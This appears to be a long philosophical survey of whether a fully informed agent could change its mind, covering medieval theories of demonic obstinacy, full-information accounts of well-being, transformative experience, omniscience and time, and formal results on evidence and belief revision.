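| Durand of Saint-Pourçain | God's decision, whatever the demon's state of mind |

Henry of Ghent, like Aquinas, places the cause of the demon's constancy within the demon, but he attributes it to the force of the demon's choice, not to how much the demon knows. On his account, an ignorant agent that chose forcefully enough would be just as constant. But Henry also thought the will could go against the intellect's final judgement, so he has to explain why it cannot also go against its own earlier choice.

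The Franciscans Olivi, Scotus, Auriol and Ockham explained the demon's persistence by outside interference. Interference was one of the six routes by which a mind might change, but in their theories it keeps a mind from changing. They disagreed about what God acts on. A habit or an excessive self-love would work through the demon's own psychology, as greed works through a miser's. In Ockham's theory, God produces the hatred itself, so it is harder to see how the demon's persistence is still its own doing.

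The theologians saw this problem, and also discussed whether a demon that must keep sinning is free. Costa (2020), in *Do Demons Continue to Sin?*, follows the debate from Aquinas to Ockham. One paradox was that the damned freely cause, at least in part, the act of will that is their punishment, yet would like to be rid of it. Unlike the damned as Rooney sees them, such a being doesn't identify completely with what it wants, and it has a standing motive to change that it cannot act on.

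Scotus's explanation varied. In his *Lectura* and *Ordinatio*, God merely withholds grace, without which no act can be fully good. In his Paris lectures, a demon can do single acts that are good in themselves but have no merit, because its will remains disordered, and the disorder depends on God's will. *The Angelic Will* gives only a version of the first account, in which the demons commit many mortal sins and could have repented of any of them, until God decrees that he will give them no more grace. It omits the self-love that Hoffmann mentions. Its summary of Scotus is more reliable on the first sin, where it reports that for him the will can go wrong without any error or inattention in the intellect. Hoffmann (2020) likewise says that Scotus tried to explain how the angels' will could be defective without any flaw in their cognition.

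Durand returned to the kind of explanation that was standard before Aquinas, which needs no theory of the angelic mind. Aquinas had not given up this kind of explanation himself. *De veritate* reports the argument that because the demons fell without anyone else's help, they should not be helped to rise. This argument is about what the demons deserve, so it would apply even if they often changed their minds.

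Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote about three centuries after Aquinas, thought that Scotus and Durand had conceded too much. Braekman (2023) explains in *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology* that Suárez distinguished between a demon being unable to repent of its past sin and being unable to do anything good in future. According to Suárez, Scotus and Durand accepted that demons persist in their sin but denied that everything they do is evil. They argued that the fall had left the demons' natural will intact, so the demons could still choose freely between good and evil acts.

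Suárez replied that this was a contradiction, because to be obstinate in evil is to be unable to choose the good. He also argued that an act is morally good only if the agent does it because it is right. A demon does everything out of love for itself, so even telling the truth or helping someone would serve a bad end, and its choices can vary only among evils.

This argument shows how a demon's final aim could spoil everything it does, but it assumes that the demon still has that aim. Braekman reports two further claims by Suárez that bear on whether a demon could lose its aim. Suárez held that the demons' sin deserves eternal punishment, and that their guilt would end only if God forgave them, which God will not do. He also traced their obstinacy to their miserable condition and the weakness of a created will left to its own strength. Neither explanation depends on perfect knowledge, so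 *The Angelic Will* could be right that Suárez sided with Scotus on whether choice must follow judgement, even though he attacked Scotus on what demons can do.

Suárez called the demons' inability to act well a moral impossibility, and said that this was enough for true obstinacy because the opposite "never occurs, not even rarely". This narrows his disagreement with Scotus, who could say that a demon keeps the power to choose the good but never uses it to repent. An observer could never tell from the demon's behaviour which account was right. They differ only over whether the demon could have chosen otherwise. The same distinction applies to a fully informed agent, since showing that it will not revise its choice is different from showing that it cannot.

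### Whether Aquinas thought that judgement forces choice

So far Aquinas has appeared as the defender of the premise, but there is a serious case that he did not think our reasons determine what we choose. Henry of Ghent accused him of thinking they do, and some modern scholars read him the same way. Hoffmann and Michon set out the worry as a short argument. Suppose Ruth's definitive judgement, all things considered, is that she should accept the job.

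1. It is not up to Ruth to prevent that, if she definitively judges that she should accept, she will choose to accept.
2. She has now made this judgement, and it is not up to her to change the past.
3. Therefore it is not up to her to avoid choosing to accept.

The fact that Ruth would have judged differently if she had grown up differently gives her no control over the choice she actually makes. Scotus would reject the first premise and say that she can choose against her judgement. Hoffmann and Michon think that Aquinas has a better answer. On his view, choice does follow the definitive judgement, but the reasons that led to that judgement did not force it.

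They give the example of someone who needs to get to New York quickly. Flying is fastest, so she concludes that she should fly. Then she considers that she also wants to save money and concludes that she should drive, or that she ought to spend more time with her family and concludes that she should stay at home. Each inference is sound, but a new consideration can displace its conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In theoretical reasoning, a valid conclusion survives whatever premises you add.

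Hoffmann and Michon agree that contrastive reasons, which are reasons to choose one option rather than another, can necessitate a decision when an agent's aims are fixed. For example, a surgeon who wants only to save a patient has such a reason if she finds a less invasive treatment that works as well as amputation. But an army doctor can also give up the aim of saving this patient because she could do more good elsewhere. When she reasons about her life as a whole, they say, her possible aims may be endless, or she may be unable to rank them. She has reasons on both sides, and she gives one set greater weight by settling on it.

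Hoffmann and Michon don't claim to have refuted every rival reading, but their interpretation fits a point that Garrigou-Lagrange himself accepted. *The Angelic Will* agrees that choice always follows the last practical judgement, and adds that the will makes the judgement the last one by accepting it. If so, the fact that a choice follows the last judgement doesn't explain why the choice is final, because the judgement is last only as long as the will doesn't reopen the question.

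This reading helps Aquinas explain how the angels could choose freely in the first place. Hoffmann, in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, treats their sin as the test case, since the angels were supremely intelligent and had no passions or bad habits to mislead them. They all acted for reasons, some for good ones and others for inadequate ones, but nothing fully explains why each angel chose as it did.

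But it makes the permanence of the choice harder to explain. If an angel considered everything before it chose, its reasons left both choices open, and they ought to leave both open afterwards. If it did not consider everything, it could later consider what it had missed, as the traveller did when she thought of her family. In either case, complete information does not explain why the angel could choose either way before its choice but only one way afterwards, so the choice itself must have changed the angel.

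Aquinas can appeal to his claim that the angel's first choice governs every later one. But he would then be conceding that the angel is constant because of what it has chosen to care about, not how much it knows.

### Options that reasons do not rank

Full attention would remove one of the two sources of openness that Hoffmann and Michon describe, because an agent that had every aim in mind could not think of another. It might still be unable to rank its aims, and philosophers have studied this possibility without reference to angels.

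Suppose Ruth has to choose between the job in another city, which is more interesting, and a job in her home town, which would let her see her parents every week. She knows everything about both jobs and has worked out all the consequences, but she finds neither better than the other. Ruth Chang and Joseph Raz deny that the jobs must then be exactly equal. The usual argument for their view is called the small-improvement argument. If the jobs were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so Ruth ought to prefer the city job if the firm added a moving grant of £1,000. But £1,000 may make no difference to a choice like this. The grant makes the city job better than it was, but still no better than the job at home.

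This means that no single scale of utility can represent Ruth's preferences. Let *c* and *h* be the utilities of the city job and the home job. If neither is greater, then *c* = *h*. Adding the grant raises the city job's utility by some positive amount *e*, and *c* + *e* is greater than *h*, so Ruth should prefer the city job with the grant. She doesn't, so no pair of numbers fits her preferences. Raz calls such options incommensurable, while Chang describes many of them as being on a par, meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

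An agent with complete information would know which job was better if there were a fact about it. A sceptic therefore can't say that one job really is better and such an agent just can't tell which, though this is often a sensible thing to say about people like Ruth. If there is no such fact, an agent with full knowledge is free to choose either job. It also seems free to switch, because the job that Ruth was free to choose on Monday is still no worse than the other on Wednesday.

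Switching can be expensive, however. On Monday Ruth accepts the city job with the grant. On Wednesday she gives it up for the job at home, which is no worse. On Friday the city firm still offers her the job, but without the grant. The city job without the grant is no worse than the job at home, so she switches again. She now has the job she accepted on Monday, and is £1,000 poorer.

More information would not have helped her. She may have known on Monday that the firm would withdraw the grant, and she could see that switching twice would leave her worse off than never switching. But neither switch looked like a mistake when she made it. On Wednesday she could intend to stay at home, and by Friday the grant was gone whatever she did.

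She could avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. This rule would forbid Friday's switch but allow Wednesday's, so she could still change her mind once without learning anything. It would also require Broome's Abraham to go on and kill Isaac, because turning back at the foot of the mountain is worse than staying at home, which he has already given up. It seems wrong that he should have to do this just because he has already walked so far.

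Bratman and Broome disagree about whether Ruth's decision on Monday gives her a reason to stick to it. Bratman's frictionless deliberators can't appeal to saving effort as a reason to stick to their plans. In later work, he argues that someone who wants to govern her own life over time has reason to stick to her plans when her other reasons don't settle the matter, and this could apply even to frictionless deliberators. If Ruth keeps switching between unranked jobs, each of her choices may be reasonable, but she isn't directing her life across the week.

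Broome denies that an intention is itself a reason. If it were, Ruth could give herself a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. He holds instead that she must act on an intention unless she repudiates it. This explains what is wrong with intending to take the city job and then absent-mindedly taking the other, but it doesn't require her to keep the intention.

Bratman's answer does more to stop the switching, but the small-improvement argument raises a difficulty for it. If Monday's decision adds only a little weight to the city job, then, as with the £1,000 grant, the city job is still no better than the job at home. Ruth's desire to govern her own life would have to carry a lot of weight, or else work in some other way, for instance by making her treat the question as closed. An agent that didn't care about governing itself over time would not have this reason not to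 switch, however much it knew.

These cases show that an agent with complete information may be free to change its plans, but not that it could change its final aim in the same way. If Ruth cared about nothing but her career, the city job would be better, and she would have no reason to hesitate. An agent whose final aim ranks every option can't switch in this way, though an agent with an aim as broad as happiness probably often can.

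## Thought experiments about a fully informed person

Complete information did not help Ruth rank her two jobs, because neither was better. But some philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew everything relevant. This definition works only if a mind could take in all the reasons at once and reach a settled preference, and critics doubt that any mind could.

### What an informed person would want

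Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds full-information theories up from a simple one, on which something is good for you if you want it. The simple theory fails because you might want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. An obvious repair is to count only what you would want if you had full information about the drug. But you might have the information without understanding it, and you might have to watch two films to know how each would affect you. So the final theory counts only what you would want if you knew about every life open to you, understood what you knew, had experienced all of those lives, and reasoned correctly about how to get what you want.

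Richard Brandt's version, published in 1979, requires less. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt called a thing good if a person would want it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she vividly and repeatedly pictures every available fact that could affect her desires, drawing on logic, public evidence and the science of her day. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objected that what is good for someone shouldn't depend on what scientists happen to know in her lifetime. Loeb still saw the appeal of such theories, because if a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to say why she should take an interest in it.

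In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a labourer with little education has an informed counterpart who has learned mathematics and wants to spend his evenings proving theorems. The counterpart need not want the labourer to do the same. Michael Smith extended the idea from a person's good to reasons for action in general. According to Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Smith thinks you have most reason to do what an omniscient and perfectly rational version of you would do in your situation, or would advise you to do.

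These theories work only if the informed person gives one answer. She could fail to do so in two ways. Her preference might be unstable, so that on Monday she wanted Ruth to take the city job and on Friday she wanted her to refuse it. Or there might be several possible informed Ruths, each with a stable preference, who disagreed. Either failure would be a problem for Railton, but only instability would show that a fully informed agent can change its mind.

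### The same facts in different forms

Velleman objects to Brandt that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that how she represents them affects what she wants. Suppose the city job comes with a fifty-minute train journey each way, 230 days a year. Ruth could think of it as fifty minutes with a book, as 383 hours a year, or as a wet platform in January. All three are accurate, but the first might leave her willing to take the job and the third might put her off. Telling her to picture the facts vividly doesn't help, because she could picture the journey vividly in any of these ways.

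One reply is that an ideally informed person would represent every fact in every way. She would then notice that fifty minutes each way and 383 hours a year are the same amount of time, and it would be irrational to let the difference in wording affect her. This reply works well for arithmetic but less well for the wet platform, because an image can put someone off without telling her anything she could check against the other descriptions. David Sobel, one of the main critics of full-information theories, later suggested counting only preferences that respond to a thing as it really is and not as someone falsely imagines it. That excludes misleading images, but it doesn't exclude Ruth's, because hers are all true.

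The objection applies to revision as well as to Brandt's definition. If on Monday Ruth thinks of the journey as time to read, and on Friday she thinks of it as a wet platform, she may change her mind even though she had every fact in view on both days. So full attention would have to include attending to the facts in the same way each time. An angel that saw everything in one unchanging act would meet this condition, but an agent could have complete information without meeting it.

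### Knowing several lives at first hand

Sobel (1994) calls the whole approach "unworkable" in the abstract of *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. His objection starts from the requirement of full experience. The informed Ruth must know what a life in the city and a life at home are each like to live before she can compare them on that basis. Sobel considers two ways she might gain this knowledge.

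On the serial model, she lives the lives one after another and remembers each as she starts the next. But her memories change the later lives. Part of what it is like to arrive in your first big city is that you have never lived in one, so someone who remembers living in ten can't find out what that is like. Baker, summarising the objection, gives surprise as another example. If an agent already had all the information, nothing could surprise it, so it would never find out how surprise feels and its information would be incomplete.

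On the amnesia model, Ruth forgets each life before she begins the next, so she comes to every life fresh, and she recovers all her memories at the end. But she may have thought in the city that life at home would be dull, and at home that life in the city would be lonely. When her memories return, she needs a standpoint from which to choose between these verdicts, and using the standpoint of either life would decide the matter in advance. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Ruth may treasure Sunday lunch with her parents partly because she will have a limited number of them.

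Several people have tried to defend the idea of a fully informed judge. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs Sobel's argument and collects the replies. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He admitted that the ranking would be imprecise, but pointed out that we can't rank ice cream flavours precisely either. Anton Tupa argued that knowing what a life is like doesn't involve evaluating it, so a judge could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

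Sobel later thought that his objection might have an answer. In the postscript to the paper in his 2016 collection, *From Valuing to Value*, he suggests that pairwise comparisons might be enough, or that we might not need to compare lives at all. We could instead score each life by how far the person's preferences are satisfied within it, giving a figure such as 74 per cent. In his review of the collection, Bramble doubts that pairwise comparisons would produce a detailed ranking. He also asks how someone's preferences about her own life could be well informed if she knew little about the lives she might have had instead.

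Pairwise comparison reduces the burden on memory, but Sobel's difficulty arises even with two lives if one of them depends on never having known the other. Tupa's reply is stronger, since a doctor can know that an illness is terrible without having had it. But accepting it means giving up the reason for having Ruth live all these lives, which was that she couldn't know what to want without knowing what each life was like.

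### When the order of learning decides the preference

The serial model also raises the question of which life to live first. Suppose Ruth cares about excitement and closeness to her family. The city life scores 6 for excitement and 2 for closeness, and the home life scores 2 and 6. She starts by giving each value a weight of 0.5, so each life is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and she has no preference.

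Now suppose that living a life makes Ruth care more about whatever that life offers. The first life she lives moves her weights by 0.2. The second moves them by only 0.1, because by then she is more set in her ways.

| Order | Final weight on excitement | Value of city life | Value of home life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City, then home | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 |
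| Home, then city | 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 |

Both Ruths have lived the same two lives and remember both perfectly, but one prefers the city and the other prefers home. The order in which a Bayesian learns ordinary facts doesn't affect her final beliefs. Whether she learns A or B first, she ends up with the degrees of belief she originally had on the supposition that both are true. Order matters for Ruth because each life changes her weights as well as her beliefs, and the first life changes her weights more than the second does. If both lives had moved her weights by 0.2, the changes would have cancelled out.

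A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that a full-information theorist could call two lives incomparable when some informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. This seems reasonable, since we don't expect a good theory to rank everything. But the theory will then offer less guidance on the choices people find hardest, because those are the choices on which their informed selves are most likely to disagree.

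Both versions of Ruth are still stable in this example. Suppose the Ruth who lived in the city first learns that the opposite order would have left her preferring home. She may feel less proud of her preference, but by her present weights she still rates the city 0.8 higher. An agent can therefore have complete information and a stable preference even if that preference resulted from an accident, such as the order of its experiences.

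### A judge who has become someone else

Even if an informed Ruth could reach a verdict, the actual Ruth might not care what it was. Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that a person's good must connect with what she can care about, and that the changes needed to make her fully informed may break this connection. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs empathy that she lacks. The woman may care no more about what this adviser wants than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the woman could protest that the adviser is "not really her".

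Rosati also argues that the adviser is impossible. Some people live with constant sympathy for others and some live quite obtusely, and normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own from which to prefer one of them. If she is right, a fully informed agent wouldn't change its mind about which life to prefer, but only because it would never have formed a preference.

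Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that a theorist could require a person to know everything she can know, instead of everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept this. Sarch (2011) attacks Rosati's starting point, arguing that all five of her arguments for linking a person's good to what that person can care about fail. Beaulieu (1997) answers that many people are already motivated in part by ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to the adviser.

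Rosati concedes part of this when she says that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint answers the concerns that made us look for a better-informed view. I may ignore a stranger's taste in chocolate, but if I ask someone for advice because she knows more than I do, I can hardly dismiss her for that same reason.

Shemmer raises a further problem for Railton's adviser. The informed self has its own aims, so we can't just ask what it wants its uninformed counterpart to want. If it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for its counterpart, we would suspect it of enjoying the counterpart's suffering. We could require it to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and the theory was meant to define what is good for a person.

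Shemmer then imagines that the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require. It now wants its counterpart to convert too, but he can reasonably refuse. If the same information permits both belief and unbelief, an informed agent could convert on Wednesday without having been irrational on Monday. Shemmer doesn't say what would set off such a conversion, so the case shows only that complete information might not prevent a change of mind.

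*On the limits of idealized values* goes further than Rosati and concludes that no hypothetical self can tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them". On this view, the actual person still decides whether to follow an informed self, and she could presumably reverse that decision.

### Experiences that alter what one wants

L. A. Paul imagines becoming a vampire to ask how anyone can choose a life without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the more familiar example of falling in love for the first time, which also changes a person's core preferences and goals.

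Paul suggests that someone who can't predict what a new life will be like can still choose it to find out what it is like. Her critics have questioned how many choices need this solution. *Transformative Decision* (2018) points out that a farmer who has a child because he needs an heir or more hands for the farm isn't basing his decision on what parenthood feels like, so Paul's problem doesn't arise for him. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that choices that lead to transformative events pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

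Full experience, if an agent could have it, would remove the ignorance that worries Paul, but it would not settle which preferences the agent should use. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether someone who foresees that a decision will change her preferences should decide by her present ones alone. Suppose that Ruth loves quiet evenings but knows that, a year after moving to the city, she would find them unbearable. Her present preferences favour staying, while her future ones would favour having moved. Learning more about how she would feel at either time can't settle which preferences she should follow.

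A defender of finality can't assume that an agent that has experienced everything is protected from later transformation. Someone who has recovered from heroin addiction knows exactly what addiction is like, but a second course of heroin would still change what she wants. An agent that foresees such a change can try to avoid the cause, but if it fails, its information won't stop its preferences from changing.

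### Knowing what time it is

An agent that knew everything would still seem to learn something new every minute. Norman Kretzmann argued in 1966 that no being could be both omniscient and unchanging, because a being that knows everything always knows what time it is. At 8:15 it knows that the time is 8:15, and a minute later it knows that the time is 8:16. Since its knowledge changes, the being changes too.

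Gel and Flynn (2025), in *Revisiting Kretzmann's Argument that an Immutable God Can't Know Mutable Reality*, show that the last step of Kretzmann's argument needs support. Suppose Gel knows that there is a cup of coffee in his kitchen. If his daughter pours it out while he is in another room, he no longer knows this, because it is no longer true, but nothing inside him has changed. Kretzmann therefore has to argue that the being's beliefs change, and that beliefs are entirely internal to the believer. Gel and Flynn think a theist can deny that God's beliefs are entirely internal, or hold that the same act of knowing could have had a different content.

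A more common reply is that the being knows the same fact in different ways at different times. *Omniscience, Tensed Facts, Divine Eternity* describes this view, on which "Today is 1 June 1984", said on that date, expresses the same content as "Yesterday was 1 June 1984", said the day after. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, God knows that an author will finish an article tomorrow, and the next day knows the same fact by knowing that the author is finishing it. Craig objects that if there are facts about what is happening *now*, an omniscient being must know those too. He grants that his argument doesn't work against someone who denies that there are such facts.

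The passage of time can affect what an agent does, whoever is right about God. A woman may know all morning that her meeting starts at noon, but she gets up only when she thinks that it is noon now. She isn't revising her choice, because she had already planned to get up at noon.

The defender of finality faces a harder case when a fully informed person dreads Tuesday's operation and is relieved on Wednesday that it is over. Arthur Prior drew attention to this kind of relief in 1959. The patient knew all along that the operation was on Tuesday, so she has learned no new dated fact, but her attitude to it has changed. If she also changed her mind about whether the operation was worth having, it would be because the pain was now in the past. An agent that cares about all times equally could not change its mind in this way, but complete information alone does not make an agent care about all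 times equally.

### Deliberating about a choice one already knows

An agent that knows every fact about the future knows what it will choose. Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about what he already knows he will do. *Against deliberation restrictions* (Pendergraft, 2014) repeats two of Taylor's examples. A governor who announces that his coming deliberations will lead him to reprieve a prisoner has evidently finished deliberating. A bridegroom who takes the flowers and guests as reliable signs that he is about to marry can't also be deciding whether to marry. According to *Taylor's Deliberation Argument* (Lee, 2004), Taylor used this principle to argue against determinism. If everything were determined, we could in principle know our choices beforehand, and then we couldn't deliberate, but we do deliberate.

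In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) gives an account of how determinists can deliberate. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork. The hiker assumes that he would take the left path if and only if he chose to, and that none of his beliefs settles whether he will take it. According to Kapitan, these two assumptions are all it takes for the left path to seem open. The hiker can even believe that his path is already determined, as long as he doesn't believe that it is the left one or believe that it is the right one.

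Kapitan also describes a Mr Hawkins, who decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, with his mind on work, he begins to wonder whether to play golf instead. He readily accepts the reminder, which shows that he hasn't given up his decision, even though he was deliberating about something he had already settled. So Taylor's principle needs amending, because a belief prevents deliberation only when the agent has it in mind. This exception doesn't apply to an agent with full attention.

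Kapitan's account explains how a determinist can deliberate, but not how an omniscient agent can, since its beliefs settle every one of its actions. Baker concludes that a perfectly rational omniscient agent is impossible, and that Smith's theory therefore fails. He allows that you can know you will mow the lawn because you have decided to, in which case your knowledge depends on your deliberation. But if an infallible oracle has told you that you will, further deliberation seems pointless. An omniscient agent would know all of its actions in the second way, even if it also knew some of them in the first. Smith can't reply that such knowledge is irrelevant to the choice, because an agent may stop responding to other considerations once it knows what it will do.

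David Hunt objected that an earlier argument of this kind confuses what will happen with what must happen. The fact that I will mow the lawn doesn't mean I lack the power to leave it alone. Baker responds with a separate argument that an omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist.

Pendergraft answers that settling what I will do is different from settling what to do. He imagines Gavin, the last of many plaintiffs to receive a settlement offer, who knows what all the others chose. If they had all accepted after thinking it over, Gavin might reasonably predict that he would too, but he would still have to decide. Baker could reply that this is only a prediction, and that an omniscient agent would be certain. But Pendergraft also denies that such an agent needs to deliberate. He argues that people weigh options because they are unsure which is best, so an agent that already knows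 can freely choose the best one without deliberating.

This is a good answer when one option is best, and it suits Aquinas's angels, who don't reason step by step. It is less helpful for an agent choosing between Ruth's two unranked jobs, because there is no best option to see.

Taylor's principle doesn't establish that a fully informed agent's choices are final. It would prevent the agent from reconsidering a choice, but it would also prevent the agent from deliberating about that choice in the first place. The principle also allows changes of mind that the agent foresees. On Monday an agent might know that by Friday it will want to leave the city, just as someone taking a sedative knows that she will soon lose interest in her book. An agent that knows its future choices is never surprised by what it does, but what it wants can still change.

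### Intuitions about minds unlike ours

All these arguments rely at some point on a sense of what a fully informed mind would be like, and people have little experience of such minds. Sobel, who defends the view that things have value because we value them, uses this point to answer critics who object that his view gives a fully informed person who cares about nobody else no reason to be decent. He replies that such a person would be too unusual for our intuitions about him to be reliable. Bramble makes a similar point against Sobel. Every creature we know likes pleasure, which may be the only reason it seems obvious that pleasure couldn't be good for a creature that was indifferent to it.

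Gwern thinks that Sobel and Loeb treat an ideal judge too much like a human being. Sobel suggests, for instance, that the informed self might go mad from the difficulty of its choices, or despise its ignorant counterpart and wish him dead. These fears may be sensible for a person with a thousand lifetimes of memories, but another kind of mind might not be at risk. Gwern says that Loeb appealed to the laws of psychology, and replies that human psychology is only one of many possibilities that physics allows.

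This reply works if Sobel's objection is that a brain like Ruth's couldn't store so many memories, since a better brain could. But if he means that nobody can remember ten cities and also know what it is like to have never left home, a better brain won't help unless it can separate the two experiences, as the amnesia model tries to do. And a theory of what is good for Ruth can't replace her with just any mind that can do this, because the theory is supposed to explain what *she* would want.

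Intuitions are most useful when they supply a counterexample to a general claim. One believable case of two equally informed people with different tastes would refute the claim that information fixes preference, and the people could have ordinary minds. Intuitions are much weaker evidence that something is impossible. Baker admits that his sense that deliberation would be pointless for an omniscient agent makes only a provisional case, since it may come from an unreflective habit of fatalistic thinking. The feeling that an all-knowing mind could never waver may have a similarly ordinary source, because people who are sure of something can rarely imagine changing their minds about it, even though many later do.

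## Formal results on learning and on preferences over time

Probability theory proves that an all-knowing agent could never change its mind because of something it learned. But an agent may still change its mind because its preferences shift over time, and economists have known since the 1950s that this can happen even when everything turns out as the agent expected.

### Why a certain belief doesn't move

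Suppose Ruth's degree of belief that the company will close the office is 0.5. She plans to ask a friend in the accounts department, who is right 80 per cent of the time. He will predict closure with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If he does, Bayes' rule raises her belief to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If he predicts that the office will stay open, her belief falls to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The two predictions are equally likely, so her expected degree of belief after asking him is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5, the same as her current one.

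The same thing happens if she starts at 0.9. Her friend will then predict closure with probability 0.74, which would raise her belief to about 0.97, and otherwise her belief will fall to about 0.69. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.9. In general, for any claim A and any evidence E that might turn up,

P(A) = P(E) × P(A|E) + P(not E) × P(A|not E).

So present belief equals the expected value of future belief. If Ruth expected the conversation to make her more confident on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

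Now suppose her initial belief is 1. It becomes 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 if her friend predicts closure and 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 if he predicts the opposite, so nothing he says can change it. In this precise sense, having all the facts rules out revision through new facts.

But the calculation is the same whether or not Ruth is right, so she would remain just as certain of something false, much as Aquinas thought that an angel keeps a judgement whether it is true or false. If she were mistaken, though, she might see something she had considered impossible. For example, if she were certain that the office would stay open and then found it boarded up, applying the rule would require dividing by zero, so the rule wouldn't determine what she should believe next.

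### What information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Suppose Ruth must choose between an option that pays 10 if an office stays open and 0 if it closes, and another that pays 6 either way. At even odds the first is worth 5, so she takes the second. If she could find out about the office first, she would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which is 8 on average, so perfect information is worth 8 − 6 = 2.

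Her friend's opinion is worth less. If he says the office will stay open, the first option is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she takes it. If he says it will close, she takes the 6. On average she gets 7, so his opinion is worth 1. The opinion of someone who was right only 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing. Even if that person said the office would stay open, the first option would be worth only 5.5, so she would take the 6 whatever she heard.

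Skyrms gives the general proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that decides now adds up each act's value over all the possible results and picks the act with the highest total. An agent that waits picks the best act for each result and then adds up. Waiting can't give a lower total, because the agent could always pick the same act whatever the result. It gives a higher total unless some single act is best for every result that might occur. The argument predates Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

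Once Ruth knows what will happen to the office, further information about it has no value to her. An agent with all the facts therefore has no motive to investigate further, which supports part of what Garrigou-Lagrange said about angels. It also has no motive to refuse another look, since looking has no drawback and would leave its choice the same.

Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change what is being observed, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best act. If a captor is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, the prisoner would do better to decide before looking.

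Other exceptions to Good's result depend on the agent's beliefs or how it chooses. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that the result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can't put a single number on the chance that the office will close. The result also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how well things are likely to turn out supposing the agent performs it, even if the act doesn't cause the outcome. Skyrms imagines an experimenter who predicts choices fairly well and has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only for people she expects to leave a further $1,000 on the table. She offers to let them look inside the box before they choose. A follower of evidential decision theory will presumably decline, because he foresees that after looking he would take the $1,000 whatever he saw, and taking it is a sign that the box is empty. He protects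 his choice by staying ignorant, which an agent who already has all the facts can't do.

### Whether to trust a later self

An agent may know something about its future beliefs without knowing what evidence will produce them. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for such cases, which he named Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r,

where Cr₀ stands for the agent's present degrees of belief and Cr₁ for its later ones. If Ruth found out today that next week she will believe to degree 0.8 that the office will close, she should believe it to degree 0.8 now. She treats her later self as an expert.

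Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. David Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ shows how this works and why many philosophers reject the principle. LSQ makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you know you will take it tonight, but now you give yourself a 0.001 chance of being able to fly. Today you would sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if you can fly. Tomorrow you would buy the same ticket back for $99, so you lose $98.90 whether or not you can fly. Even so, it would be absurd to start believing now that you can fly. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt, since you expect to reason badly, rather than an inconsistency in your current beliefs.

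Briggs collects several other exceptions. Someone eating spaghetti tonight may know that she will forget this dinner and will later think there is only a 10 per cent chance that she ate spaghetti, because she eats it at one dinner in ten. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when you arrive. You are now walking through the mountains, so you know how the coin landed. Nobody will alter your memory, but you would remember the mountains whichever way you had come, so once you arrive, your confidence that you came through them will fall to 0.5.

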